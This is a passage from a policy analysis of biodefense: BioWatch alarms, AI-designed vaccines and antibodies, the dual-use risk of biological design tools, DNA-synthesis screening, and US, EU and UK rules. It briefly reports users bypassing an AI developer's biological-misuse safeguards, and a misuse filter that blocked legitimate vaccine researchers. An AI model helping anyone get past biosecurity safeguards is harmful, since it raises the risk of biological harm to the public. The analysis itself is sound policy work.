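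Alarm fatigue hardly applies to BioWatch committees either. With 149 alarms in about 30 areas over 12 years, the average area had one roughly every two and a half years, so lack of practice is more likely to be the problem. That would change if cities installed detectors that raised an alert every few days, as the cancelled trigger programme might have done. The experiments also measure mistakes on cases with a known answer, and nobody can score a committee's judgement about a real attack that way.

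### Whether a human check is safe by default

The usual argument for a human check is that it can only help, because the person will agree with the machine when it is right and stop it when it is wrong. The Denver officials are an example. The argument is strong for mass medication, because the time a check takes matters little compared with the harm it can prevent, and the committee can use evidence that no detector has.

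In the Pentagon case, the people who doubted the result were on the scene but had no part in the decision. The value of a human check therefore depends on whether the right people see the evidence before the action starts, and on what happens while they are deciding. Locked-up mail can wait for a person with little harm, but air intakes that stay open until someone answers the phone may be spreading the pathogen, so a human check there exposes people to the danger by default. BD21's designers accepted some of this risk, which made sense only because its first alerts would have been so unreliable.

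Human review can also become a formality if the official sees only a red light and a risk score. Without controls or raw data to examine, the official can do little except agree or refuse on instinct. As far as anyone knows, refusing every time would have been right for more than twenty years, but it would fail when an alarm was real. Agreeing every time would bring back the problems of full automation and add a delay.

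Exercises could test whether a committee is really judging each alarm. Organisers could mix false alarms with simulated attacks that come with the evidence a real one would produce, without telling members which is which. They could then count how many simulated attacks the members dismissed, how many false alarms they acted on and how long they took. Exercises can't reproduce the fear of closing a station, but they would provide some evidence on whether people recognise a real attack, which the operating record does not. DHS already runs exercises and training. When GAO reviewed summaries of them in 2015, it could not tell what effect they had on response times, and in some of them more than half of the jurisdictions still wanted more guidance on how to respond.

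## Published tests of AI-designed countermeasures and their dual-use risk

When a committee judges an alarm to be real, there may be no vaccine or drug for the pathogen if it is new. In an automated countermeasure pipeline, software uses the pathogen's genetic sequence to predict the shapes of its proteins, then proposes vaccines or antibodies that should act against them. A laboratory makes and tests the most promising proposals, and the results inform the next round of designs. Safety trials, manufacture and authorisation come afterwards.

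Because the software needs only the sequence, a team anywhere in the world can begin before it has a sample of the pathogen. Antibodies are the clearest example of the time this could save. In 2020, researchers in the United States isolated their first COVID-19 antibodies from the blood of some of the first infected patients in North America, so the work could not start until people had caught the disease. The National Academies expect future software to design antibodies directly and remove that wait.

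AI structure prediction saves less time in vaccine development than its speed suggests. In 2020, researchers took six weeks to publish the spike protein's structure. During that time, vaccine designers worked from presumed structures of related viruses and reused a design feature that other scientists had spent years developing for one of them. The first vaccines received emergency authorisation within a year. Even if AI had saved the full six weeks, it would have shortened that time by only about an eighth.

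The later steps in developing a countermeasure depend on trials in people and on manufacturing. Volunteers' immune systems take weeks to respond, and rare side effects appear only after many people have received the product. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes laboratories where AI runs experiments with little or no active human participation. These laboratories could shorten the rounds of design and testing but would not shorten trials in people.

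### Three published cases

The best-known test of an automated design team is the Virtual Lab, which researchers at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a non-profit research centre, published in July 2025. A person gives a scientific problem to an AI agent that acts as the head of a laboratory (Stanford University, 2025). This agent then recruits other agents to play specialists, such as a chemist and a computer scientist, and they hold meetings, with one agent acting as a critic.

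The team asked the agents to design nanobodies (small proteins that work like antibodies) that would attach to recent variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents produced 92 designs within a few days. CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* reported that two of them bound to the variants' spike protein in laboratory tests.

People contributed only about 1% of the words in the agents' discussions, which understates their role. They chose the problem, gave guidance at key moments and did all the laboratory work. The abstract of *The Virtual Lab* describes the human part as "high-level feedback". James Zou, one of the senior researchers, said the agents had solved the problem "from start to finish", but the agents' part ended with a list of designs. A protein that sticks to a virus is still far from being a medicine, which has to stop infection, last in the body and be safe. No human team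 worked on the same task for the same few days, so it is hard to say whether two successes in 92 is a good result.

The vaccine SKYCovione got much further. The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design created it with computational methods during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the National Academies, it was the first computationally designed protein medicine to complete a Phase III trial, the large final test before approval, and it received emergency authorisation. It is the strongest of the three cases because it shows that a computer-designed product can pass every stage, although people ran the trials in the ordinary way. One success is little evidence of how often such designs fail, because failures attract less attention.

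The third case is a coronavirus vaccine from the University of Cambridge and its spin-out company DIOSynVax. It is the first vaccine with an entirely computer-designed active component to reach a human trial, according to *New ‘universal vaccine’ technology could protect from future virus outbreaks* (2026), an announcement by NIHR, Britain's public funder of health research. The designers used machine learning to look for features common to a whole family of viruses in genetic sequences collected by surveillance programmes around the world. They aim to protect people even against viruses in the family that have not yet infected humans.

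The trial gave the vaccine to 39 healthy volunteers and found it safe. It did not test whether the vaccine prevents illness, so NIHR went too far in writing that the result "proves the effectiveness" of the new design method. The immune effect was "modest", according to South China Morning Post's *First AI-designed ‘universal vaccine’ tested in humans* (2026). Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) explained that most volunteers already had immunity from earlier vaccines and many were exposed to the virus during the study, so the researchers could not easily isolate the new vaccine's effect. The volunteers did develop antibodies against parts of the virus that stay the same across strains, as the designers intended.

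The next trial will recruit more than 200 people, according to Hello Rayo's *New AI vaccine could stop future pandemics, Cambridge researchers say*. A larger trial is also needed to assess safety. Even if the vaccine caused no serious reactions in the 39 volunteers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 13.

### Design errors as false positives

At this stage, a false positive is a design that the software recommends and the laboratory rejects. By that definition, the Virtual Lab produced 90 false positives and two real hits, a positive predictive value of about 2%. That would be poor for most medical tests, but it is roughly fifty times better than the 1 in 2,400 calculated for a single alarm in the invented detector network. Errors also do much less harm here, because a failed design wastes some materials and laboratory time, while a false alarm can lead to the evacuation of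 a station.

The share of designs that work determines how much testing a team has to do. Jason Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, gives figures for proteins that bind to a chosen target. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, puts the best success rate at one in a thousand in 2022 and about half in 2025. From these rates one can work out how many designs a laboratory must test to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that works:

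| Share of designs that work | Designs to test |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the best rate in 2022) | about 3,000 |
| 2 in 92 (the Virtual Lab) | about 140 |
| 1 in 2 (the best rate in 2025) | 5 |

The Virtual Lab's result and Kaelber's figure for the same year differ by more than twentyfold. Some targets are much harder than others, and researchers differ in what they count as success, so one project's reported success rate is a poor guide to the next project's. The table also assumes that designs fail independently. If every design in a batch relies on the same mistaken prediction of the target's shape, they will all fail, and testing more of them will not help.

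When AI speeds up design, laboratory testing becomes the slow step. John Pak, whose laboratory tested the Virtual Lab's nanobodies, said the system "gave us more work, in a sense", because it supplied more ideas to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes validation as the new bottleneck in science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, says that AI-generated designs often fail and need real-world testing. But it says testing them is much faster than producing designs by hand, so the tools can speed up research even with a high failure rate.

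An error does more harm the later it is found. A candidate that fails in a human trial wastes months and exposes volunteers for nothing, and in an outbreak it may have taken the place of a better one. Errors that survive until mass use do the most harm, and trials cannot catch all of them. A trial that vaccinated 30,000 people would have only about a 30% chance of including even one case of a side effect as rare as the paralysis reported after the 1976 swine flu vaccine. Health agencies must therefore keep watching for side effects after a vaccine's release, however good the software that designed it.

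Design errors are easier to learn from than false alarms because a laboratory usually finds out within days or weeks whether a protein binds, and developers can use each failure to improve the model. Laboratories can easily measure the software's positive predictive value, but its sensitivity is mostly unknown because they test only the designs it recommends and don't learn how many good ones it rejected.

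### Why tools built for defence raise concern

A biological design tool has to learn how changes to a protein affect its function before it can propose a better antibody. This general knowledge of biology applies whatever the user's purpose. Developers can exclude data on dangerous pathogens from a model's training, but the National Academies warn that this may also make the model worse at designing vaccines.

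Experts at a January meeting raised concerns that general-purpose chatbots may give more people the knowledge to cause harm, and that specialised design tools may increase what skilled people can do (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Refusing harmful questions helps with the first problem but does little about a specialist who runs a design tool on a private computer.

Many of these tools are free to download. RAND, a US research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading tools for their potential for misuse. They placed 13 in the highest category of concern, according to RAND's page for a follow-up project, *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that about three-fifths of the most worrying tools were fully open source, though this is partly a result of the method,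 because accessibility counted towards a tool's rating. It also cites a survey that found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools. Many of the rest may not need any, but once a tool is openly released, its developers cannot add safeguards to copies that people already have.

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some users had bypassed its safeguards against biological misuse. The Congressional Research Service notes that these users were working scientists and that Anthropic did not claim they intended harm.

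### What the assessments concluded

Expert opinion on these tools has shifted since late 2024. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the published studies and concluded that the tools of that time posed no immediate risk. It also found much of the research speculative or weak in its methods, so its conclusion offers only limited reassurance.

*AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), the National Academies' summary of the conclusions they reached in March 2025, reports that existing tools could design harmful molecules such as toxins, but that the danger would probably be local. The tools had limited ability to make an existing pathogen more dangerous on an epidemic scale, and none could design a completely new virus. The committee's main reasons were that there was too little suitable data to train such models and that digital designs were still hard to produce physically.

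Part of that verdict, its claim about what no tool could do, was out of date in less than a year. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described a model that had generated a heavily modified virus from scratch. The virus infects bacteria and cannot infect people, so the result does not show that software could do the same for a human disease.

The Academies had allowed for this by recommending an "if-then" strategy, in which agencies decide in advance which new datasets or abilities would change the risk, watch for them, and reassess when one appears. Agencies then don't have to predict how fast AI will improve, but somebody has to choose the triggers well and have the authority to act on them.

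The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not settle how large the risk is. AI systems now match or exceed experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, and in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models might help novices. Researchers also face legal limits on testing the risk directly, and governments classify much of the relevant evidence.

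### Whether skill and data still stand in the way

Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deterrence by Resilience* that abilities once limited to state programmes are increasingly available to others because AI models, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation lower the barriers to both misuse and innovation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) ran an exercise about a fictional AI-assisted pandemic and concluded that misuse was a plausible near-term risk. Such an exercise can reveal gaps in a government's plans, but it provides little evidence of how likely an attack is because it assumes that one happens.

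Some experts, however, think novices still face serious obstacles in getting equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out difficult procedures. Kaelber writes that these doubters include biologists who are also AI experts and have worked on virus design. Kaelber himself thinks AI already beats experts at some design tasks but cannot invent wholly new viruses or replace the supplies needed to make a virus. He also worries that dismissing the risk leaves countries unprepared.

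Two randomised studies published in February 2026 bear on this disagreement. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), novices attempted biology problems on a computer, and those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices in a physical laboratory and found no significant difference between the groups in how many completed the work.

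Together the two results fit the sceptics' view that AI supplies knowledge but hands-on skill is harder to acquire, though they do not prove it. A trial can miss a modest benefit, and a trial of novices does not show what a trained scientist could do with the same help. The models also date from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger. The safest reading is that laboratory skill was still a real barrier in 2025.

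Laboratory results may not carry over to practice for either defenders or attackers. The American Society for Virology's *Artificial Intelligence and Virology* warns that AI tools that do well in controlled studies can struggle with incomplete data and changing conditions. The warning is about public health tools, but it also applies to promises of rapid cures, and there is no obvious reason why an attacker's tools would avoid the same problems.

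If physical work is the main barrier to misuse, it is also the step that countermeasure developers most need to speed up. Automated laboratories would help vaccine developers test thousands of designs, but they would also reduce the need for the skill that sceptics expect to limit misuse. The National Academies note that making a single protein, such as an antibody, is far easier than making a virus, which gives defenders an advantage in the laboratory. Defenders are at a disadvantage later, because a medicine has to pass trials and reach millions of people. Kaelber expects AI to deliver cures before harms. That may be right for individual treatments, but a treatment that has only shown promise in the laboratory would not help much in an outbreak.

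### What removing people changes

Human review of a design pipeline matters more for catching harmful requests than for catching faulty designs. A faulty design will usually fail in the laboratory even without review. A harmful product could pass its laboratory tests because it would do what the user asked for, so someone has to ask what the product is for.

Edward You, a former FBI agent who helped develop the 2010 US guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA, makes a similar distinction in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026). He writes that officials had to ask what people were ordering and with what intent. They made much more progress on the first question, where they had more expertise, than on the second, which involves understanding human behaviour. He also wants at least as much attention paid to how AI can help solve biosecurity problems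 as to how it might make them worse.

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that more autonomy and less human oversight may make harmful activity harder to detect or interrupt. It suggests human review for higher-risk work. These companies sell the agents, so their caution carries some weight, but they also have an interest in setting their own rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that when an agent acts on its own, people have fewer chances to step in before its mistakes do damage.

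A second AI can replace some of this checking. Zou called the Virtual Lab's critic agent "quite essential" and said it reduced invented content. But the same large language model runs the critic and the agents it criticises, so the critic may miss their mistakes. Pak's experiments were a better check because they did not depend on the model. The Virtual Lab also keeps a transcript, but it is useful only if somebody with the right expertise reads it before the next step.

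Human review also has drawbacks, mostly for legitimate researchers. When expert vaccine designers tried to use AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, to develop a vaccine against mpox, a control against misuse blocked their access for several weeks. For a team working on a fast-moving outbreak, that delay could cancel out most of the time the software saves.

Such mistakes are common for the same reason that most alarms for rare events are false. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 scientists use a design tool and ten of them intend harm. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly stops 1% of the others would block about 1,000 honest users, and only about 1 blocked user in 110 would be dangerous. Refusing all of them would be wasteful. A specialist could instead spend an hour reviewing each case, which would take a little over half a working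 year in total, and a company could easily afford that. Developers could also vet vaccine teams before an outbreak, so that the people with the most urgent requests would not have to wait for review.

A reviewer who sees 110 harmless requests for every dangerous one may start approving them by habit, much as the radiologists accepted wrong advice from their software. Giving the reviewer fewer and more important decisions would help. A design on a computer is easy to delete and does no harm until someone makes it, so software design rounds need less supervision than the step from file to physical material. The National Academies call DNA synthesis a critical chokepoint between the digital and the physical, which is why governments have aimed many of their screening rules at the companies that make DNA.

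## Laws, official guidance and proposals

Screening DNA orders is one of several points where someone must make a decision before the process can continue. The rules for most of the other points were written before anyone expected software to do the work, so they don't mention it. They assign the decision to a minister, an agency or a local official, but contain much less about who is responsible for a mistake.

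### Alarms

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, set out what a government must do when it learns of a possible international health threat. Amendments that WHO's member states adopted in 2024 took effect in September 2025. National officials must assess a report of an urgent event within 48 hours. They consider whether the harm to public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread across borders, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Countries must always notify WHO of smallpox and three other diseases. The amended text specifically lists clusters of severe respiratory disease with a new or unknown cause among the events to assess, which would cover the first reports from Wuhan.

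Under this procedure, WHO may consider unofficial reports, including those collected by EIOS software, which scans the news. Before acting on them, it must consult the country concerned and try to have them verified. The country must reply within 24 hours, although an acknowledgement is enough at first. An automated alert can therefore start an official inquiry within a day, but the government that has to answer may have reasons to delay.

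Only WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency, after hearing from an expert committee. The amendments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". Countries face no penalty for late or mistaken notifications, and the committee that now oversees how they apply the Regulations cannot punish them. A country that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourists, so the incentives favour waiting. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026, so even its status under the older text is in doubt.

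In the United States, state law determines which diseases doctors must report, and states pass the figures to CDC voluntarily. States and cities hold most of the power to close places and quarantine people. The federal government can detain travellers who may be carrying certain diseases into the country or between states, and it controls the national stockpile of medicines. The FBI investigates suspected attacks. The health secretary can declare a public health emergency for 90 days at a time. This releases money and relaxes some rules, but it does not put the federal government in charge of a city's response.

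This division limits how far DHS could automate the response to a BioWatch alarm. The department pays for the collectors but has no general power to close a city's stations, so it could connect an alarm directly to a closure only if the station's operator agreed. A building's owner needs much less permission to change its ventilation. Ventilation is therefore the easiest action to automate legally, as well as the easiest to justify given how rare attacks are.

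An official who evacuates a station because of a false alarm answers mainly to voters and superiors. Federal law bars most claims for damages over a federal agency's policy judgements, and many states protect their own officials in similar ways, so the passengers would have little chance of compensation.

### Testing

No regulator has to approve an air detector before a city relies on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to clear laboratory tests used to diagnose patients, but air detectors are not used for that. There is guidance instead, most of it from the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

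GAO's 2015 audit of BioWatch included best practices, developed with outside experts, for testing systems that give a yes-or-no answer about a threat. These include involving the system's users from the start, planning trials with proper statistical design and looking for the conditions in which the system fails. Doing this early lets agencies fix design faults in a prototype, which is much cheaper than fixing them in 600 machines.

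GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* followed in 2020. Under the guide, assessors independent of a programme identify the technologies it cannot work without and rate each one from 1, where scientists have observed only the basic principle, to 9, where the system has worked in real operations. GAO advises agencies not to start full development until level 7, when a prototype has worked in the setting where people will use it.

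The scale's highest level suits biodetection poorly. A network could qualify for level 9 after twenty years of daily filter changes without ever having detected an attack. The scale measures how mature a technology is, and a mature technology can still be too insensitive for its purpose. An agency therefore also needs performance requirements, which DHS never set for BioWatch.

None of this guidance binds DHS. GAO can recommend practices, and Congress can withhold money or write them into law. Inside the department, the under secretary for management approves the largest purchases and would have to explain a bad one.

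Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, DHS can approve a product, such as a detector, as an anti-terrorism technology after reviewing evidence that it works. The law then limits the seller's liability, but only for claims arising from a terrorist attack. A company would therefore be better protected if its approved detector missed a release in an attack than if a false alarm led to an airport evacuation.

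### Countermeasures

A new vaccine or drug cannot reach the US public in an emergency without at least three official decisions:

1. The secretary of homeland security, defense or health determines that there is an emergency, or a threat that could cause one.
2. The health secretary declares that the circumstances justify the emergency use of a type of product.
3. The FDA authorises the particular product. It must find that the disease is serious, that the product "may be effective", that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available.

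"May be effective" is a much lower standard than ordinary approval requires. Officials can also take the first two decisions in advance, as they did for an anthrax antibiotic in 2008. In 2020, the declaration for COVID-19 drugs and vaccines came almost eight months before the first application to authorise a vaccine, which the FDA decided in three weeks. Most of the time is therefore spent outside these legal steps, and a faster design pipeline would not make them a serious bottleneck unless it produced far more candidates than the agency could review.

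Two other rules shorten the path to approval. When it would be unethical to test in people whether a drug works, as with inhaled anthrax, the FDA can accept evidence from animals, though it still requires safety data from people. Since 2022, if the FDA has accepted a company's underlying technology in one product, the company may be able to reuse some of that evidence for the next. The rules apply to the product, not the software that designed it, and the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug applications does not cover drug discovery. In Britain, the medicines regulator will work with a new AI Biosecurity Lab on preparing for emergencies and regulating AI-designed medicines, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

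Protection from liability requires a separate declaration by the health secretary under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005. It protects those who make, distribute or give a countermeasure, or plan its use, from lawsuits over injuries, except in cases of wilful misconduct. People with serious injuries can apply to a federal compensation fund, usually within a year, but it has paid only a small share of the claims over COVID-19 products. In 1976 the government took the place of the swine flu vaccine's makers in court, so injured people could still sue.

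The PREP Act's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who supplies a "research tool" used to design or develop a covered product. An AI company whose model proposed a harmful antibody would therefore have a good argument that it was immune too. If everyone involved acted in good faith, quite possibly nobody would be held liable in court for a design error that testing missed. That makes the FDA's decision more important, because it is the last point at which somebody can be held to a standard.

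### Whether the EU AI Act covers outbreak software

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines mostly by a list of uses. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook summer calls to action*, a law firm's briefing, describes the revised timetable. Whether an outbreak system is high-risk depends on what it does after it finds something:

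| What the software does | Position under the Act | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Watches news, hospital visits or sewage for outbreaks | Not on the list | – |
| Dispatches emergency crews or sets their priorities, or ranks emergency patients | High-risk | December 2027 |
| Protects a public water supply, for example by shutting it off | Probably high-risk, as a safety component | December 2027 |
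| Diagnoses patients | Usually high-risk, as a medical device | August 2028 |
| Serves only military, defence or national security purposes | Outside the Act | – |

No court has tested these boundaries, because the duties have not started. Most systems in use today, such as EIOS or a syndromic surveillance algorithm, seem to fall outside the high-risk rules. A European version of BD21, whose alerts would have called out first responders, would probably fall under them if DHS's European counterpart were a civilian agency. An algorithm outside the rules could come under them if somebody connected it to a dispatch system.

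One of the high-risk duties, human oversight, suits biosurveillance well. Providers must design a system so that people can oversee, override and stop it, and so that they stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The authority that uses the system must assign oversight to someone with the training and the power to do it. The degree of oversight has to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so the duty does not ban software from acting alone.

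Providers must also declare how accurate their system is, but the Act sets no minimum. A detector of rare events could truthfully be declared 99.99% accurate even if nearly all its alarms were false. In an emergency, a national authority can allow a high-risk system to be used before its assessment is complete, for reasons of public security or to protect life and health. An outbreak is the obvious case for this exception, but untested software could also do the most damage during one.

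### DNA orders and AI models

The three jurisdictions have chosen different combinations of binding and voluntary rules for the tools that could help to make a pathogen:

| | Screening of DNA orders | Evaluation of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Binding on those who take federal money for life sciences; full force in October 2027 | Voluntary at federal level |
| European Union | Proposed law for all sellers and makers; adoption expected in 2027 | Binding for the most powerful general-purpose models |
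| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024; ministers considering a law | Voluntary |

The United States has the newest screening policy, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline in President Trump's executive order. The details here come from NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two of its biosecurity staff. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check who the customer is, screen each order with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised.

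The previous framework, from 2024, relied largely on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Now NIST will test the screening software and the suppliers, and a buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Buyers therefore have a strong reason to choose their suppliers carefully.

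Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report the concerns they cannot resolve. As with filters on design tools, most of the people flagged will be honest. How many reports reach the FBI, and how many an agent can follow up, will depend on standards that NIST has not yet written. Those standards would be the place to set any limit on wrongly flagged orders.

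The policy's main limit is that it works through grants, and an estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A later president could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on available funding. Only Congress can bind private buyers and sellers. A Senate bill that Tom Cotton introduced in January would direct the commerce secretary to require DNA makers to screen their orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate bill with a House bill early in 2027.

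Makers of synthetic DNA mostly support such a law, which is unusual for an industry facing regulation. One reason is that firms that screen have to compete with firms that save money by not screening. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that the rules could entrench large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. They expect American rules to reach well beyond the United States, because US buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases and foreign suppliers who want their business would have to screen too. China has no national policy on screening, but its largest suppliers belong to an industry consortium whose members promise to screen.

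The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would cover every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU. Member states would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on research funding and mandatory regulation. Britain, the United States and the EU have roughly taken these three routes, respectively, so it may be possible to compare the estimates with real results within a few years.

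The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to all users and providers operating in the country, but nobody enforces it. In August, ministers were considering whether to amend existing law to make screening compulsory, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). Laboratories would have to verify that customers were legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities.

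The EU has the strictest rules for AI models. Since August 2025, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models there have had to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The code of practice that many of these companies follow lists biological weapons among those risks. These duties mostly do not cover specialised biological design tools, because they are not general-purpose models. In the United States, an order that President Trump signed in June asks companies to voluntarily give the government access to their models, but does not require government approval for releases. California requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that models help with biological weapons, but does not require the models to pass a test. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' cooperation.

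A separate White House policy from July deals with dangerous life-science research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the director of the National Institutes of Health, who wrote that some categories of research are too risky to pursue and that researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk work.

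### The main proposals of 2026

Four documents from this year recommend what governments should do next. All four say that AI can help defenders and that DNA orders need better screening. They differ mostly on who should act first and whether companies should have any obligations.

OpenAI's June plan starts with giving government scientists, national laboratories, and approved companies and non-profit groups access to its models for biodefense. OpenAI would decide who qualifies, and users would be monitored and could lose access. The plan rules out dangerous research that makes pathogens more harmful, and promises to publish general findings where doing so creates no hazard. Governments would provide places to test the models, pay for validation and modernise their purchasing.

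That last request would make it easier for agencies to buy OpenAI's products, and the plan contains no offer to let anyone else decide whether a model is safe to release. The plan's more useful idea is to test AI in preparedness exercises, with clear measures of whether readiness improves, and to use the exercises to find where human review remains essential. The plan would be much more credible if a company published the results of exercises in which its model had not helped.

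In its July update, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI the sixteenth technology priority in a programme it began in 2021. It wants the federal government to invest in surveillance, countermeasure design, tools to identify a pathogen's origin, marks that make AI-designed sequences traceable, and secure facilities for testing models before release. The Commission notes that no federal rule requires developers to evaluate biological risk before releasing a model. It also wants the government to share threat information with AI companies, and cites OpenAI's plan for this idea.

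*Deterrence by Resilience*, which Sherwood-Randall and colleagues published at Harvard's Belfer Center in August, is by far the broadest of the four. Its title refers to the idea that an attack becomes less attractive if the country can detect it, trace it and recover quickly. One chapter covers detection, including who should pay for a monitoring system and govern it. Others cover prevention, attribution and response, and appendices cover pending bills and developers' liability for the biological risks of their models. Companies are least likely to raise liability in their own plans, and it is also among the least settled of these subjects under current US law.

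The most specific proposal comes from Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official who now sits on the Bipartisan Commission. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, describes a 2023 alert in which H5N1 bird flu had infected a father in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed that the trigger for a briefing would be sustained spread between people. They found no unusual rise in nearby emergency room data compared with earlier years, so they waited.

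In this example, a rule agreed in advance specified which evidence officials should look for and stopped two alarming cases from triggering a commitment of billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments. But this was one decision to wait that turned out well, so as evidence it has the same weakness as the BioWatch alarms that officials disregarded.

Panjabi proposes three similar triggers for AI. The first is evidence that someone without advanced expertise used AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert. The second is an order for a dangerous AI-generated sequence. The third is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. He also proposes independent testing of models before release, tools for tracing AI-designed sequences, and wider screening wherever digital designs become physical material.

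These pairs work differently from his 2023 rule. Independent testing and tracing are mostly ways to find out whether a trigger has occurred, so governments would need them beforehand. Wider screening also makes more sense now than after the barrier has fallen. The response on the day the evidence arrives, such as withdrawing a model or restricting access to it, remains undecided. People could also disagree about what counts as "substantially", the kind of dispute a trigger is supposed to prevent, and someone would have to be responsible for declaring that the trigger had been met.

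Lee's RAND study, *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), develops a similar "if-then" approach for specialised design tools. It maps the tools' hazardous capabilities to thresholds and the thresholds to policy responses, with steps that officials can take in advance. This approach is closer to the 2023 rule, and it covers the tools that the EU's duties for general-purpose models mostly leave out.

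### Who pays and who benefits

Panjabi's main complaint is about voluntary agreements. In October, President Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi objects that the accord leaves the companies largely responsible for deciding when a risk is serious enough to act on. A company making that decision about its own product has to weigh lost sales from a false alarm against the harm from a missed risk, which falls mostly on other people.

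AI companies have supported some binding rules. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for a law on DNA screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The law would mainly bind DNA makers rather than AI companies, though some DNA makers also signed. Anthropic's chief executive went further that month, saying that AI models should have to undergo outside testing for risks including biological weapons. Compulsory testing would cost Anthropic something, but it would probably cost smaller competitors more.

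The companies are also becoming funders. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit organisation that the Cabinet Office announced in October, will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's half consists of computing power, credits for its models and access to them, and Anthropic's consists of credits, access and technical support. Free use of the best models is valuable to researchers, but up to two-thirds of the lab's initial backing can be spent only on the backers' own products, which would make it awkward for the lab to report that a cheaper statistical method raises fewer false alarms.

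### The missing numbers

Neither OpenAI's plan nor the Bipartisan Commission's update sets a tolerable rate of false alarms. The Commission wants anomaly detection across human, animal, plant and environmental data, which would add many data streams that can raise an alarm, but it does not estimate how many alerts health departments could investigate. OpenAI wants partners to determine where AI improves "signal quality", but gives no figure for the quality required. Panjabi's three triggers have no numbers either.

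A single national limit on the false-alarm rate would be a mistake, because the tolerable rate depends on what an alarm sets off and how many people are available to check it. A short policy document therefore doesn't need to set one, but it should require each programme to choose its own limit before buying anything. GAO has been asking DHS for something close to this since 2015.

The two documents also lack a rule for when software may act without a person. OpenAI comes nearest. It wants experts to review its models' scientific output and exercises to show where review is essential, but it does not distinguish between closing an air intake and releasing a stockpile. The laws make that distinction only by implication. Emergency authorisation and liability protection both require a named official, so software cannot lawfully start a mass vaccination with a new product. US federal law has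 no general rule on whether a person must decide before software changes a building's ventilation, closes a station or issues a public warning.
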